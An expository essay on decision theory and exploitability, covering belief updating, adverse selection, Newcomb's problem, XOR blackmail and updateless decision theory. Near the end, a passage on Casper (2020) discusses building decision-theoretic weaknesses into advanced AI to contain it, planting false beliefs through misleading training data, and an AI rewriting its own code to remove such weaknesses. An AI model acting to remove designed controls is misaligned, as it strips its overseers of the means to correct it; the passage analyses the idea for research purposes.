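Their proof generalises the example. A contract's expected value is linear in the probability that the lot is good, and the one in the example breaks even at 0.8. The inspector's reports can only justify beliefs of 0.3 or 0.7, so the agent is wrong whenever it accepts. If any signal moves the agent's belief outside the range of justified beliefs, some contract looks profitable at that belief but loses money on average at every justified belief. With two states and two signals, any overreaction moves the belief outside this range. With more signals than states, the agent can overreact to a middling report and still hold a belief within the range, so this construction may not work.

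An agent that usually updates correctly is still exploitable if it occasionally overreacts or reads an unfavourable report as a favourable one. A wrong prior can have the same effect. Judged from the true rate of good lots, the purchasing agent with the outdated prior overreacted to every "buy" report.

### Why underreaction is safe, up to a point

An agent that moves only to 0.6 or 0.4 makes mistakes too. After a favourable report, it turns down a contract that gains 1 on a good lot and loses 2 on a bad one, forgoing an expected surplus of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1. It also accepts some contracts it should refuse. If a contract gains 2 on a good lot and loses 1 on a bad one, the agent accepts it after an unfavourable report, because at 0.4 it seems to be worth 0.2. At the correct posterior of 0.3, it is worth −0.1. But the agent also accepts this contract after a favourable report, when it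 is worth 1.1, so it averages a gain of 0.5 over both reports.

von Beringe and Whitmeyer prove that this always happens: no menu can push an underreacting agent's average below its outside option. With a single contract, the argument needs only the fact that expected value is linear in belief. If the agent wrongly accepts, the contract is worth something at the agent's belief and loses at the correct posterior. The agent's belief lies between the correct posterior and the prior, so the contract must also be worth something at the prior. Correct posteriors average to the prior, so an agent that accepted after every signal would on average get exactly that positive amount. Refusing after some signals can only raise its average. If the contract looks bad at a belief between the prior and the correct posterior, it is worse still at the correct posterior, so the refusal is right.

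A longer menu doesn't help the counterparty. Suppose it adds a second contract to draw the agent away from the 1.1 the agent gains after a favourable report. The second contract must look better than the first at 0.6 but worse at 0.7. Because both values are linear, the second contract then also looks better at 0.4. The agent therefore chooses it over the first after either report, so keeping the first contract on the menu has no effect.

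The general proof adds contracts one at a time. It first removes every contract that the agent would wrongly turn down after some signal, which never helps the agent. It then takes a contract with a non-negative value at the prior and makes it the agent's fallback, in place of refusing. By the previous step, the remaining contracts cannot push the agent's average below the fallback's value at the prior. Restoring the right to refuse can only help, because the agent now refuses only when every contract is truly bad.

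Distrust can make an agent underreact to a signal. If the agent assumes there is an even chance that the inspector just tossed a coin, it gives a favourable report on a good lot a probability of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6, and its posterior is 0.6 instead of 0.7. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) shows that an agent cannot, conversely, overreact to surprising signals under every possible signal rule. People mostly underreact in experiments that state the prior and the signal, and von Beringe and Whitmeyer suggest that this is because underreacting is safer. Professional forecasters and investors, however, tend to overreact.

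Despite its safety, underreaction can leave an agent with less when its information improves. Whitmeyer (2023) gives an example in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*. A contract gains 20 or loses 30, so it is worth accepting if the probability of a gain is above 0.6. The prior is 0.5, and the agent moves its belief only half as far from the prior as it should. If a signal brings the correct posterior to either 0 or 0.75, the agent accepts in the second case and averages 5. A more detailed signal splits the 0.75 into 0.625 and 0.875, both of which still justify accepting. But at 0.625 the agent's belief is only 0.5625, so it refuses, and its average falls to about 4.6.

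### What if the counterparty knows more?

The theorem protects an underreacting agent only if the counterparty knows neither the signal nor the state. A counterparty that sees the inspector's report can offer the contract that gains 2 or loses 1 only after unfavourable reports. The agent whose posterior is 0.4 accepts, loses 0.1 on average, and has no gains after favourable reports to offset the loss. An agent that updates correctly is still safe, because it refuses any contract with an expected loss at the correct posterior.

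A counterparty that knows the quality of the lot can exploit even the correct updater. When the lot is bad, it offers the agent a contract that gains 3 on a good lot and loses 1 on a bad one. The agent's belief that the lot is good never falls below 0.3, where the contract seems worth 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2, so it accepts every time and loses 1. When the lot is good, the counterparty offers the reverse contract, which pays if the lot is bad. Reacting less to the inspector doesn't help, since even an agent that ignored every report and stayed at 0.5 would accept the same contracts and lose the same amount.

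For an agent that draws no conclusion from the offer itself, the results are:

| What the counterparty knows besides the agent's rule | Overreacts (0.9 or 0.1) | Underreacts (0.6 or 0.4) | Updates correctly (0.7 or 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Exploitable | Safe | Safe |
| The inspector's report | Exploitable | Exploitable | Safe |
| The quality of the lot | Exploitable | Exploitable | Exploitable |

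To avoid the problem in the bottom row, the agent should treat the offer as evidence. It should estimate how likely this counterparty would be to make this offer if the lot were good, and how likely if it were bad. Here the counterparty would make the offer only if the lot were bad, so the agent should refuse the offer regardless of what the inspector reports.

People often fail to make this inference. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) illustrates the failure with a used car priced at $1,000. The car is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. The seller knows which it is and agrees to sell only the lemon. A buyer who ignores what the seller's agreement reveals values the car at $1,500, and so pays $1,000 for a lemon. Eyster and Rabin call such buyers cursed, and rate them from 0, for fully rational,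 to 1, for entirely ignoring what the seller's agreement reveals. In the experiments they analysed, every value between 0 and 0.6 fitted behaviour better than full rationality, except in one condition of one experiment. *Financial markets where traders neglect the informational content of prices* (Eyster, Rabin and Vayanos, 2019) extends the model to a financial market, where cursed traders trade more than rational ones.

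### When no bet is worth taking

If both sides reason fully about offers, bets based only on private information disappear. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) proves this for traders who do not like risk, agree on how to interpret evidence, and have already made every exchange that benefits them all, so that none of them still needs to trade for insurance or convenience. Suppose these traders then receive private information. If it is common knowledge that a trade is acceptable to everyone (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on), then none of them strictly prefers it to no trade. Otherwise, they could have agreed beforehand to make the trade in exactly those circumstances, which contradicts the assumption that they had already made every mutually beneficial exchange.

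Milgrom and Stokey's example shows how far the reasoning has to go. Two traders consider an even-money bet of one dollar on a claim, with the first betting that it is true and the second that it is false. One of five clues occurs, and each trader can only narrow it down:

| Clue | Probability with claim true | Probability with claim false | First trader knows it is | Second trader knows it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
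| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose clue 3 occurs. The first trader thinks the claim is true with probability 2/3, and the second thinks it is false with probability 2/3, so both want to bet. Looking one step ahead doesn't stop them. The first trader knows the clue is 3 or 4, and a simple calculation would lead the second to accept in either case, so the first seems to learn nothing from the acceptance.

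But the second trader should refuse on seeing "4 or 5". The first trader would recognise clue 5 and refuse, so the bet could go ahead only on clue 4, when the claim is probably true. The first trader can work this out, and so expects the second to accept only on clue 3, when the odds are even. By similar reasoning, the second trader expects the bet to go ahead only on clue 3. Neither expects to gain, so if both dislike risk even slightly, both refuse.

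A rule that considers only the counterparty's immediate motive can therefore fail where full reasoning succeeds. A committed agent can avoid the problem by refusing all pure bets with better-informed parties. But if it also refused all trade with them, it would miss worthwhile deals, because a seller may be offering goods for ordinary reasons, such as having surplus stock.

Whether the agent should buy then depends on the mix of sellers. With the original prior of 0.3 and an inspector who is right nine times in ten, honest sellers, who offer the next lot on the pile, get clean reports on 27 good lots for every 7 bad ones. A lot with a clean report from an honest seller is therefore worth about 0.59 to the agent. If other sellers offer only bad lots that they know will pass, and the agent loses 1 on each, it should buy on a clean report as long as those sellers account for less than about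 37% of the clean reports it sees.

### Prices that allow for informed traders

If the agent can set its own prices, it can make the same allowance in them. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) shows how a stock-exchange dealer can do this. The dealer quotes an ask price for selling a share and a bid price for buying one before knowing who the next customer will be. Some customers have inside information, while others trade for personal reasons, such as a need for cash. The dealer will have no reason to regret a trade if the ask is the expected value of the share given that the next customer wants to buy, and the bid is the expected value given that the next customer wants to sell.

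Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and 20% of customers know which. The rest buy or sell with equal probability. If the share is worth 100, the next customer buys with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If it is worth 0, that probability is 0.4. A purchase therefore raises the chance that the share is worth 100 to 0.6, so the dealer's ask should be 60 and, by the same reasoning, its bid should be 40. At these prices the dealer loses 40 to each informed customer and gains 10 on average from each of the others, so it breaks even, because 0.2 × 40 = 0.8 × 10. A dealer who ignored the evidence in each order and quoted 50 for both would lose an average of 10 per customer.

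Committing to quotes of 40 and 60 is safe for the dealer only while at most 20% of customers are informed. If the informed share is r, the dealer's average profit per customer is 10 − 50r, so it breaks even at 20% and loses 10 at 40%. The quotes must also move after each trade. After a customer buys at 60, the correct quotes for the next customer are 50 and about 69. If the dealer kept selling at 60, an informed customer could keep returning and gain 40 each time. Automated market makers that quote by a fixed formula face this danger.

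Uninformed customers bear part of the cost of this protection, because they pay 10 more than the share's average value when they buy and receive 10 less when they sell. Some will stay away. Suppose each uninformed customer gains 15 from trading, and so will buy for up to 65 or sell for as little as 35. With 20% informed customers, they all still trade. With 40%, the ask would have to be 70, so the uninformed buyers leave. Anyone still willing to buy must then know that the share is worth 100, so the only safe ask is 100. The same happens on the selling side, and the market closes. The dealer loses nothing, but the 60% of customers who are uninformed each miss a gain of 15, an average of 9 per arrival.

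Glosten and Milgrom observe that a closed market tends to stay closed, because trading would reveal some of the inside information and no one is trading. The market reopens only when the insiders leave or their information gets out some other way. They attribute part of this waste to the requirement that the dealer break even on every trade. Everyone could be better off if the dealer accepted losses on some trades and recovered them on later ones. For example, a dealer with some monopoly power could do this under a rule that limits the gap between its buying and selling prices.

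## Which decision theories lose money to a predictor with private information?

A dealer who sets prices to allow for informed traders treats other people's choices as evidence. When the counterparty can predict the agent, the agent's own choice is also evidence of what the counterparty predicted and how it acted on that prediction. Decision theories differ on whether an agent should take this evidence into account. A counterparty who knows which theory the agent follows can design an offer accordingly.

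The standard test is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. Beforehand, a predictor that is right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise.

Causal decision theory judges an act by its effects. The agent's choice can't change what is in the closed box, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whether the closed box is full or empty. The causal agent therefore takes both, but the predictor usually foresees this, so the agent averages only $11,000. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz still defends the choice, arguing that each person who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than they would have got by taking only the closed box.

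Evidential decision theory judges an act by what the agent should expect given that it performs the act. If the agent takes only the closed box, that box is full with probability 0.99, so the expected payoff is $990,000. If it takes both boxes, the closed box is full with probability 0.01, so the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes only the closed box.

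Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a third theory in *Functional Decision Theory*. A functional agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. The predictor has a model of the same function, so the prediction varies with the output, much as two calculators give the same answer to the same sum. The functional agent also takes one box, but unlike an evidential agent, it ignores merely statistical correlations between its act and the world.

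In simplified notation, with V for the value of the outcome, a for the act and F for the output of the agent's decision function, each theory picks the a that maximises:

- causal: E(V | do(a))
- evidential: E(V | a)
- functional: E(V | do(F = a))

The term do(a) means setting the act to a and changing only what the act causes. The functional version also changes everything else that depends on the function's output.

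The causal agent forgoes a great deal of money in Newcomb's problem, but it isn't exploited. It still leaves with at least $1,000, and nobody profits by offering it the boxes.

### An offer that loses money for a causal agent

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which a seller profits from a causal agent, who does worse than by buying nothing. The seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the agent may buy one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in every box she predicted the agent would not buy. Both sides know her predictions are right 75% of the time.

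At most one of the two boxes is empty, so the agent's probabilities that each box is full must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 0.5 or more. The causal agent expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from that box, so it buys it. But whichever box it buys is full only if the seller predicted wrongly, which has a probability of 0.25. The agent's average return is therefore 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and the seller gains $0.25 on average.

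The agent's mistake is to estimate the chance that a box is full without considering that it is about to buy that box, because buying it does not cause it to be empty. Once it has paid, it treats the purchase as ordinary evidence and agrees with the seller that the box is worth only $0.75. The agent can foresee this regret, but it still buys under causal decision theory. An evidential agent uses the probability of 0.25 from the start and buys nothing. Eyster and Rabin's cursed buyers made a similar error when they ignored what the seller's agreement revealed, whereas the causal agent ignores what its own choice reveals.

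A much less accurate seller can also make money. Suppose her prediction of which box the agent will buy is right 55% of the time, and she puts $2.10 in the other box. The causal agent still expects to gain at least 0.5 × $2.10 − $1 = $0.05, but it loses an average of $1 − 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.055. She can profit with any accuracy above one half if she adjusts the amount she puts in the box. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

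The seller doesn't need to know more than the buyer about what is in the boxes, because the causal agent would lose just as much if an outside predictor filled them and gave them to the seller sealed. This answers the objection that losing to a better-informed bookmaker doesn't show that a bettor is irrational.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The agent knows that it will buy a box if it sees them, and it cannot bind itself to refuse. It takes that future purchase as given, so it expects to lose $0.25 and pays the $0.20. It could have kept all its money by refusing both offers. The trap only requires the agent to follow causal theory on Tuesday. An evidential agent that knew it would reason causally the next day would pay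 too, and so would an owner who could not reprogram the agent in time.

A causal theorist can reply that changing one's mind between Monday and Tuesday is not a sign of irrationality. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, a causal agent would pay before the prediction to bind itself to taking one box, but after the prediction it would take both. Evidential agents have similar reversals. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that in those cases something relevant changes between the two choices, such as the agent losing its influence over the prediction. Here the seller has made her prediction by Monday, and nothing relevant changes before Tuesday.

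### Randomising, deliberating and refusing to buy

If the seller could not predict a fair coin, a causal agent that tossed one to choose a box would find $3 half the time and gain $0.50 on average. But causal decision theory never gives the agent a reason to prefer tossing the coin, because a lottery between two boxes is worth no more than the better box. The agent is at most indifferent, and if it breaks ties alphabetically, it remains predictable.

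The seller can also discourage randomising. If she watches the agent and empties both boxes when it tosses a coin, the toss causes a loss. A causal agent takes that into account, so it goes back to choosing a box outright and loses $0.25 as before. If the seller cannot watch and instead leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a coin toss, she may lose the sale, because an agent that suspects this won't buy. A software agent may also have no way to randomise that the seller cannot predict.

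Another defence is for the agent to deliberate until its choice is stable. As the agent leans towards the first box, it takes this as evidence that the box is empty, so the second box looks better. Leaning towards the second box has the opposite effect. Declining is also unstable, because an agent sure that it would decline would think both boxes were probably full and want to buy one. Its choice is stable only when it thinks it is equally likely to pick either box. Each box then seems to have a 50% chance of being full, so buying still looks worth $0.50, and the agent buys. This helps only if the seller cannot predict the final pick. If she is still right 75% of the time, the agent loses the same $0.25.

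The simplest defence is to refuse to buy, but a causal agent needs a reason to refuse that is consistent with its theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider letting the agent choose a whole policy on Monday and follow it on Tuesday. Refusing both offers is certain to beat paying the $0.20, so this prevents the certain loss. It doesn't help when the boxes are the only offer, because the seller has already made her prediction and the agent had no earlier chance to choose a better policy.

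A more promising change is to let the agent keep several probability distributions and judge each act by the worst of them. Each box is probably empty under at least one distribution, so buying either looks bad and the agent declines. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is worth $1,000 more under every distribution. However, the agent also refuses some favorable purchases. If a harmless seller had put $3 in a box chosen at random, the agent would turn down an expected gain of $0.50 unless it could rule out the worse possibilities.

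### A truthful letter that makes an evidential agent pay

Evidential agents are vulnerable to a different scheme. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a stock-trading AI that believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in. The scandal would cost it $150 million. A researcher with a reputation for honesty obtains the AI's source code, can use it to predict the AI's actions perfectly, and finds out whether there is a scandal.

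The researcher then sends the AI a letter asking for $100 million, but only in two situations. Either there is no scandal and the AI will pay when it gets the letter, or there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. The researcher explains this rule in the letter but doesn't reveal which situation has occurred.

An evidential agent that receives the letter reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and that if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. It pays, although the payment has no effect on whether the scandal happened.

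The researcher can foresee this and so writes whenever there is no scandal. An agent known to pay therefore loses, on average,

0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

An agent known to refuse gets the letter only when there is a scandal, and sends no money. Its average loss is 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million, the same as if the researcher did not exist. The evidential agent loses $99.6 million more on average because it is willing to pay, even though the researcher has told it nothing false.

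The scheme depends on what the researcher knows and when the researcher writes. If the researcher asked for money regardless of the scandal, paying would give the agent no evidence about it. The chance of a scandal would be 0.4% either way, and the evidential agent would refuse. Because the researcher writes only in the two chosen situations, paying is perfectly correlated with the absence of a scandal among the cases in which a letter arrives. A researcher who did not know whether there was a scandal could not create this correlation. The letter's meaning also depends on the recipient, because a known payer receives it only when there is no scandal and a known refuser receives it only when there is one.

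A scandal is so unlikely that the researcher needs an accuracy of about 99.8% to get the full $100 million from the evidential agent. At 99% accuracy, a refuser would get a letter by mistake in about 1% of cases, where there is no scandal, and correctly in about 0.4%, where there is a scandal. A refuser holding the letter would then face only a 28% chance of a scandal, for an expected loss of about $43 million. The evidential agent would refuse to pay $100 million but would pay $40 million.

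Smaller payments are much easier to extract. Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story with a rumour of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage to a house, and a demand for $1,000. They call it XOR blackmail, after the logical term for exactly one of two statements being true. If the chance of termites is 1% and the predictor is right 90% of the time, a homeowner who gets the letter faces about an 8% chance of termites if she refuses and about 0.1% if she pays. An evidential homeowner would pay $1,000 for that difference, even though paying doesn't change whether the house has termites.

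### Does self-knowledge help?

Defenders of evidential theory have an answer to an older case of the same kind, in which smoking doesn't cause cancer but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An evidential agent seems bound to give up smoking, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. The philosopher Ellery Eells replied that an agent who knows its own desires can take its urge to smoke into account, and that smoking then provides no further evidence about the lesion.

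Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this reply fails against the letter, because the agent would pay even with perfect self-knowledge. The researcher predicts the final act, so refusing would still be evidence of a scandal whatever the agent knew about its desires. The argument depends on the prediction tracking the act this closely. If the researcher had looked only at the agent's inclinations, and the agent knew exactly what the researcher had seen, the agent could work out the prediction. Before choosing, it could then infer from the letter whether there was a scandal, so it would have no reason to pay.

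Deliberating until the choice is stable doesn't help either, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, since an agent that expects to pay still prefers paying. An evidential agent would refuse if it were completely certain that it would refuse, because it cannot estimate the consequences of an act to which it assigns zero probability. But someone would have to give it that certainty, which in practice means that its owner would have worked out the right answer and built it in as a fixed rule. Such a rule is a good defence for the owner, provided the researcher knows about it.

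### When refusing prevents the threat

A causal agent that receives the letter refuses to pay, because paying doesn't affect the scandal. A functional agent also refuses, because it reasons that a different decision would change when letters arrive but not the chance of a scandal.

The two theories disagree about a second threat from Soares and Fallenstein. The researcher now has a computer virus that will crash the market, costing the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each, unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The researcher dislikes risk and releases the virus only if the agent is almost certain to pay. Once the virus is out, paying does prevent the crash, so causal and evidential agents pay. A functional agent would refuse, so the researcher never releases the virus.

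With perfect prediction in the last two cases, the average results are:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Two boxes for sale | Scandal letter | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | $11,000 | −$0.25 | −$0.6 million | −$100 million |
| Evidential | $990,000 | $0 | −$100.2 million | −$100 million |
| Functional | $990,000 | $0 | −$0.6 million | $0 |

An updateless agent would also refuse to pay in the virus case, but the same reasoning leads it to pay in a problem called counterfactual mugging.

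The bottom row holds only if the functional agent correctly identifies what depends on its decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a general method for working this out from observation, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. A real seller may predict customers' choices from sales records without modelling how any of them think. If a functional agent treats such a prediction as merely correlated with its choice, it will reason like a causal agent, buy one of the two boxes, and lose $0.25.

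### Could such a predictor exist?

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, only partly accepts the common objection to all these cases, that no one will ever meet such a predictor. Newcomb's problem requires very little accuracy, since evidential and causal decision theory disagree whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Neal argues that a predictor could achieve this with ordinary statistics, by sorting people into categories and recording how many in each took one box. When predictions are made this way, Neal recommends taking both boxes.

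Neal thinks near-perfect prediction of a person would require simulating their thoughts in such detail that the simulation was itself conscious, and the person choosing could not tell whether they were the original or the simulation. Even causal decision theory then recommends taking one box. The chooser has an even chance of being the simulation, in which case taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If the chooser is the original, taking one box forgoes $1,000. The average gain for the original is therefore 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

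Neal's strongest doubts are about a two-stage version of Newcomb's problem in which people first choose their boxes and then bet on whether the prediction was right. Some people who plan both steps using causal decision theory will find that each plan looks worse as soon as they settle on it. They keep switching until time runs out, so the outcome depends on exactly when that happens. Neal argues that predicting them with even 80% accuracy would require simulating details as small as a stray thought about dinner. Neal suggests that Oesterheld and Conitzer's offer might be impossible for the same reason, but leaves the question open.

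That suggestion would keep the causal buyer from losing money only if switching back and forth were nearly as unpredictable as a coin toss, because the seller profits by predicting correctly more than half the time. The record of the rock-paper-scissors program makes it doubtful that people can be that unpredictable. The objection is stronger against the scandal letter, because its full demand requires an accuracy that Neal thinks only a simulation could reach.

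The objection largely fails for software. Neal notes that a predictor could copy an AI running on an ordinary digital computer, run the copy faster in an identical artificial environment, and get a perfect prediction, provided the AI receives nothing unexpected from outside while it decides. An agent that browses the web or takes messages from other people is harder to predict perfectly, but the seller of the two boxes doesn't need a perfect prediction.

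### Building in a weakness on purpose

If a flawed decision theory makes an agent easy to exploit, its designers might install one deliberately to control it. Casper (2020) develops this idea for AI systems that match or exceed human intelligence in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*. Casper hypothesizes that even a highly capable system can have a lasting flaw that makes it choose badly in rare situations but hardly affects it otherwise. Causal and evidential decision theory are natural candidates, since they agree in most everyday decisions and fail only in unusual ones. Casper discusses such flaws both as possible tools for containing an AI and as dangers to its designers.

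Designers could introduce the flaw through training. Casper argues that a system that learns only from what actually happened will tend towards evidential behaviour. In Newcomb's problem, for example, it would learn that taking one box goes with higher rewards. If it also learns from what it would have received by choosing differently with the same boxes, it will tend towards causal behaviour. When the two boxes are for sale, a system that learns only from its actual purchases finds that it loses $0.25 on average and stops buying. A system that is also shown the $3 it could have had in the other box keeps getting evidence that favours buying. With the scandal letter, training on actual results is the dangerous method, because the system would find that refusals came with losses of $150 million and payments with losses of only $100 million.

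Casper also suggests that misleading training data could give an evidential system a false belief that a harmful act is correlated with good outcomes for agents like itself. Whoever planted the belief could then steer the system towards almost any behaviour.

Such a flaw might not last. Casper points out that a causal agent expecting to face Newcomb's problem would choose to rewrite its own code so that it no longer followed causal decision theory. An agent able to modify itself might therefore remove the weakness before its designers needed it. Anyone else who could predict the agent well enough could also exploit it, by selling it empty boxes or sending it letters.

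## Does refusing to update on new information protect an agent?

An agent that could rewrite its own code would want a decision theory it had no reason to replace later. Causal and evidential agents lack one, since both can foresee situations in which they will abandon a plan they now think best. An updateless agent avoids this by keeping to the policy that was best according to its prior. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines the conditions under which such agents would keep their decision rule. This stability doesn't make an agent safe against a better-informed counterparty, because its safety then depends almost entirely on whether its prior is right.

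### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) provides the main test case for updateless decision theory (UDT). An honest and perfectly accurate predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns of the game only when Omega explains the rules, reports that the coin landed tails and asks for the money.

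Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. After the toss, paying just costs $100, so causal and evidential agents refuse. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that both would have seen the value of agreeing to pay if asked beforehand.

Hardly anyone disputes that an agent given the chance before the toss should sign a contract to pay. The disagreement is over whether an agent that never had that chance should pay too. Some argue that it gains nothing for its $100, because the coin did not land heads. Others reply that an agent that pays only under contract will end up poorer on average than one that pays without a contract.

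Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) was the first full statement of the theory. Dai's agent is a program that receives an input and must return an output. For each possible output, it works out what would happen if it returned that output for that input wherever anyone runs or predicts it. In Nesov's game, the output "pay" costs $100 in one branch and earns $10,000 in the other, so the program returns "pay".

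An updateless agent must choose a policy instead of a single act and, as *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) shows, must also stop conditioning on what it has observed. An agent that first learned that the coin had landed tails, and then looked for the best policy, would give the heads branch no weight and choose to refuse. The paper treats functional decision theory, as originally defined, as this kind of updatelessness combined with a different notion of causality.

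### How an updateless agent uses information

"Updateless" is a slightly misleading name, because the agent still reacts to what it sees. In one of Dai's examples, an AI must state the probability that the next ball drawn from an urn will be red, and it is scored on accuracy. The urn starts with five red and five white balls. The policy with the best average score is to state the share of red balls among those remaining, which is the same answer Bayes' rule gives. Soares and Fallenstein note that conditioning on observations is usually the best policy.

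The two approaches lead to different choices when an agent's response in one situation affects what it gets in another. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes such a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it. Bob, who can predict her policy, then gives his honest probability that the card is high, and Alice loses the square of that number in dollars. When she holds a low card, she is tempted to show it because she would then lose nothing. But if that is her policy, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card. Showing low cards costs her $0.50 on average, while never showing costs her $0.25. An updateless Alice keeps her low card hidden without having to promise to do so.

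### Who receives the benefit

In both the card game and the mugging, the agent takes a loss to benefit a version of itself that doesn't exist. In the card game, the Alice who holds a low card pays $0.25 for the sake of such a version. Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* calls these cases mixed-upside and contrasts them with all-upside cases, in which the agent that keeps to the policy is itself better off.

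In a variant of the mugging known on LessWrong as the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays makes $9,900 either way, while one that reasons only about the branch it is in refuses and gets nothing. Always paying therefore doesn't require the agent to accept a loss in one branch for a gain in another. The same is true of refusing to pay in the virus case when prediction is perfect.

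In an all-upside case, the agent can confirm afterwards that it gained from the policy, but in a mixed-upside case the gain is in a branch the agent knows to be unreal, and its size depends entirely on the prior. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) illustrates this with an Omega that returns a week after the mugging and asks for money again, explaining that it has used the same coin toss. The prior still gives each outcome a probability of one half, so the expected value is unchanged and the agent pays again. After a year of weekly visits, it has paid $5,200 because of a single toss that it lost in the first week.

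### Why a correct prior rules out exploitation

Let P_π(s) be the probability, by the agent's prior, that situation s arises if the agent has policy π, and let u(s, π) be the agent's payoff in that situation. A situation includes whatever the counterparty privately knows. The policy is then worth

V(π) = Σ P_π(s) · u(s, π)

If the agent can always refuse, and refusing always leaves it with its outside option of 0, then the policy of refusing everything is worth 0. The best policy, π*, cannot be worth less than another policy the agent could have chosen, so

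V(π*) ≥ V(always refuse) = 0

If the prior is also correct, the agent actually gets V(π*) on average. No counterparty that the prior describes can exploit the agent, even one that knows the state of the world and has read the agent's code. The subscript in P_π is essential because counterparties look at the policy before deciding whom to approach and what to offer, so a prior that gave the right frequencies for some other policy would not be enough.

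Correct updating gives no such guarantee. A causal agent facing the virus has only true beliefs and still pays.

The guarantee applies to the average across branches, not to each branch. It also assumes that refusing carries no penalty. If some counterparties punish agents that refuse, always refusing is worth less than 0, and the lower bound also falls below 0.

A counterparty can therefore exploit an updateless agent that can walk away only if the prior is mistaken or the designer misused it. The prior's probabilities may be wrong, like the purchasing agent's outdated 0.3, or it may leave out a possibility. The designer may also have chosen the policy as if situations arrived at random, when a seller was picking out bad lots of the right weight.

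### Frauds who only ask

Nesov's agent knows that Omega is honest. Suppose instead that it cannot tell real muggers from frauds, who have tossed no coin and would never pay anyone. A policy of paying earns $4,950 on average for each real mugger and loses $100 to each fraud. With f frauds per real mugger it is worth

$4,950 − $100 × f

which is positive as long as f is below 49.5. A real mugger asks for money only half the time, because on heads it pays out instead. At the break-even point, therefore, only one request in a hundred is genuine. An agent can be right to pay strangers nearly all of whom are lying to it.

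Suppose the agent's designer counted the frauds when nobody was known to pay, and found five per real mugger. Paying looks worth $4,450. But once the policy is visible, a fraud can collect $100 by sending a message, so more frauds appear. When there are 60 per real mugger, the agent averages −$1,050, and the frauds are exploiting it in the strict sense. The designer's count was accurate, but the designer should have used the number of frauds that a policy of paying would attract.

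One reader of Nesov's post raised the related worry that other predictors might reward the opposite behaviour. Nesov replied that the agent doesn't commit to give the money "to anyone who asks", only to give it in the exact situation described. This is a good answer if the agent can recognise that situation, but the frauds make sure it can't.

If frauds can ask for free, the agent should refuse everyone and forgo the $4,950, but if asking costs them something, it can do better by paying at random. If each request costs a fraud $20, an agent that pays slightly less than one time in five gives frauds less than $20 per request on average, so they stay away. If Omega rewards the agent on heads with the same probability that the agent would have paid on tails, the policy is worth almost 0.2 × $4,950 = $990 per real mugger. The policy fails if frauds can predict the agent's random draws, because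 they will then ask only when it is about to pay.

### Nomegas and rigged questions

The reader illustrated the worry with a second predictor, No-mega (usually written Nomega), which asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to any agent that would have refused to pay Omega. If the agent will meet Nomega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 on average and refusing is worth p × $10,000. The agent should therefore refuse if p exceeds about 33%.

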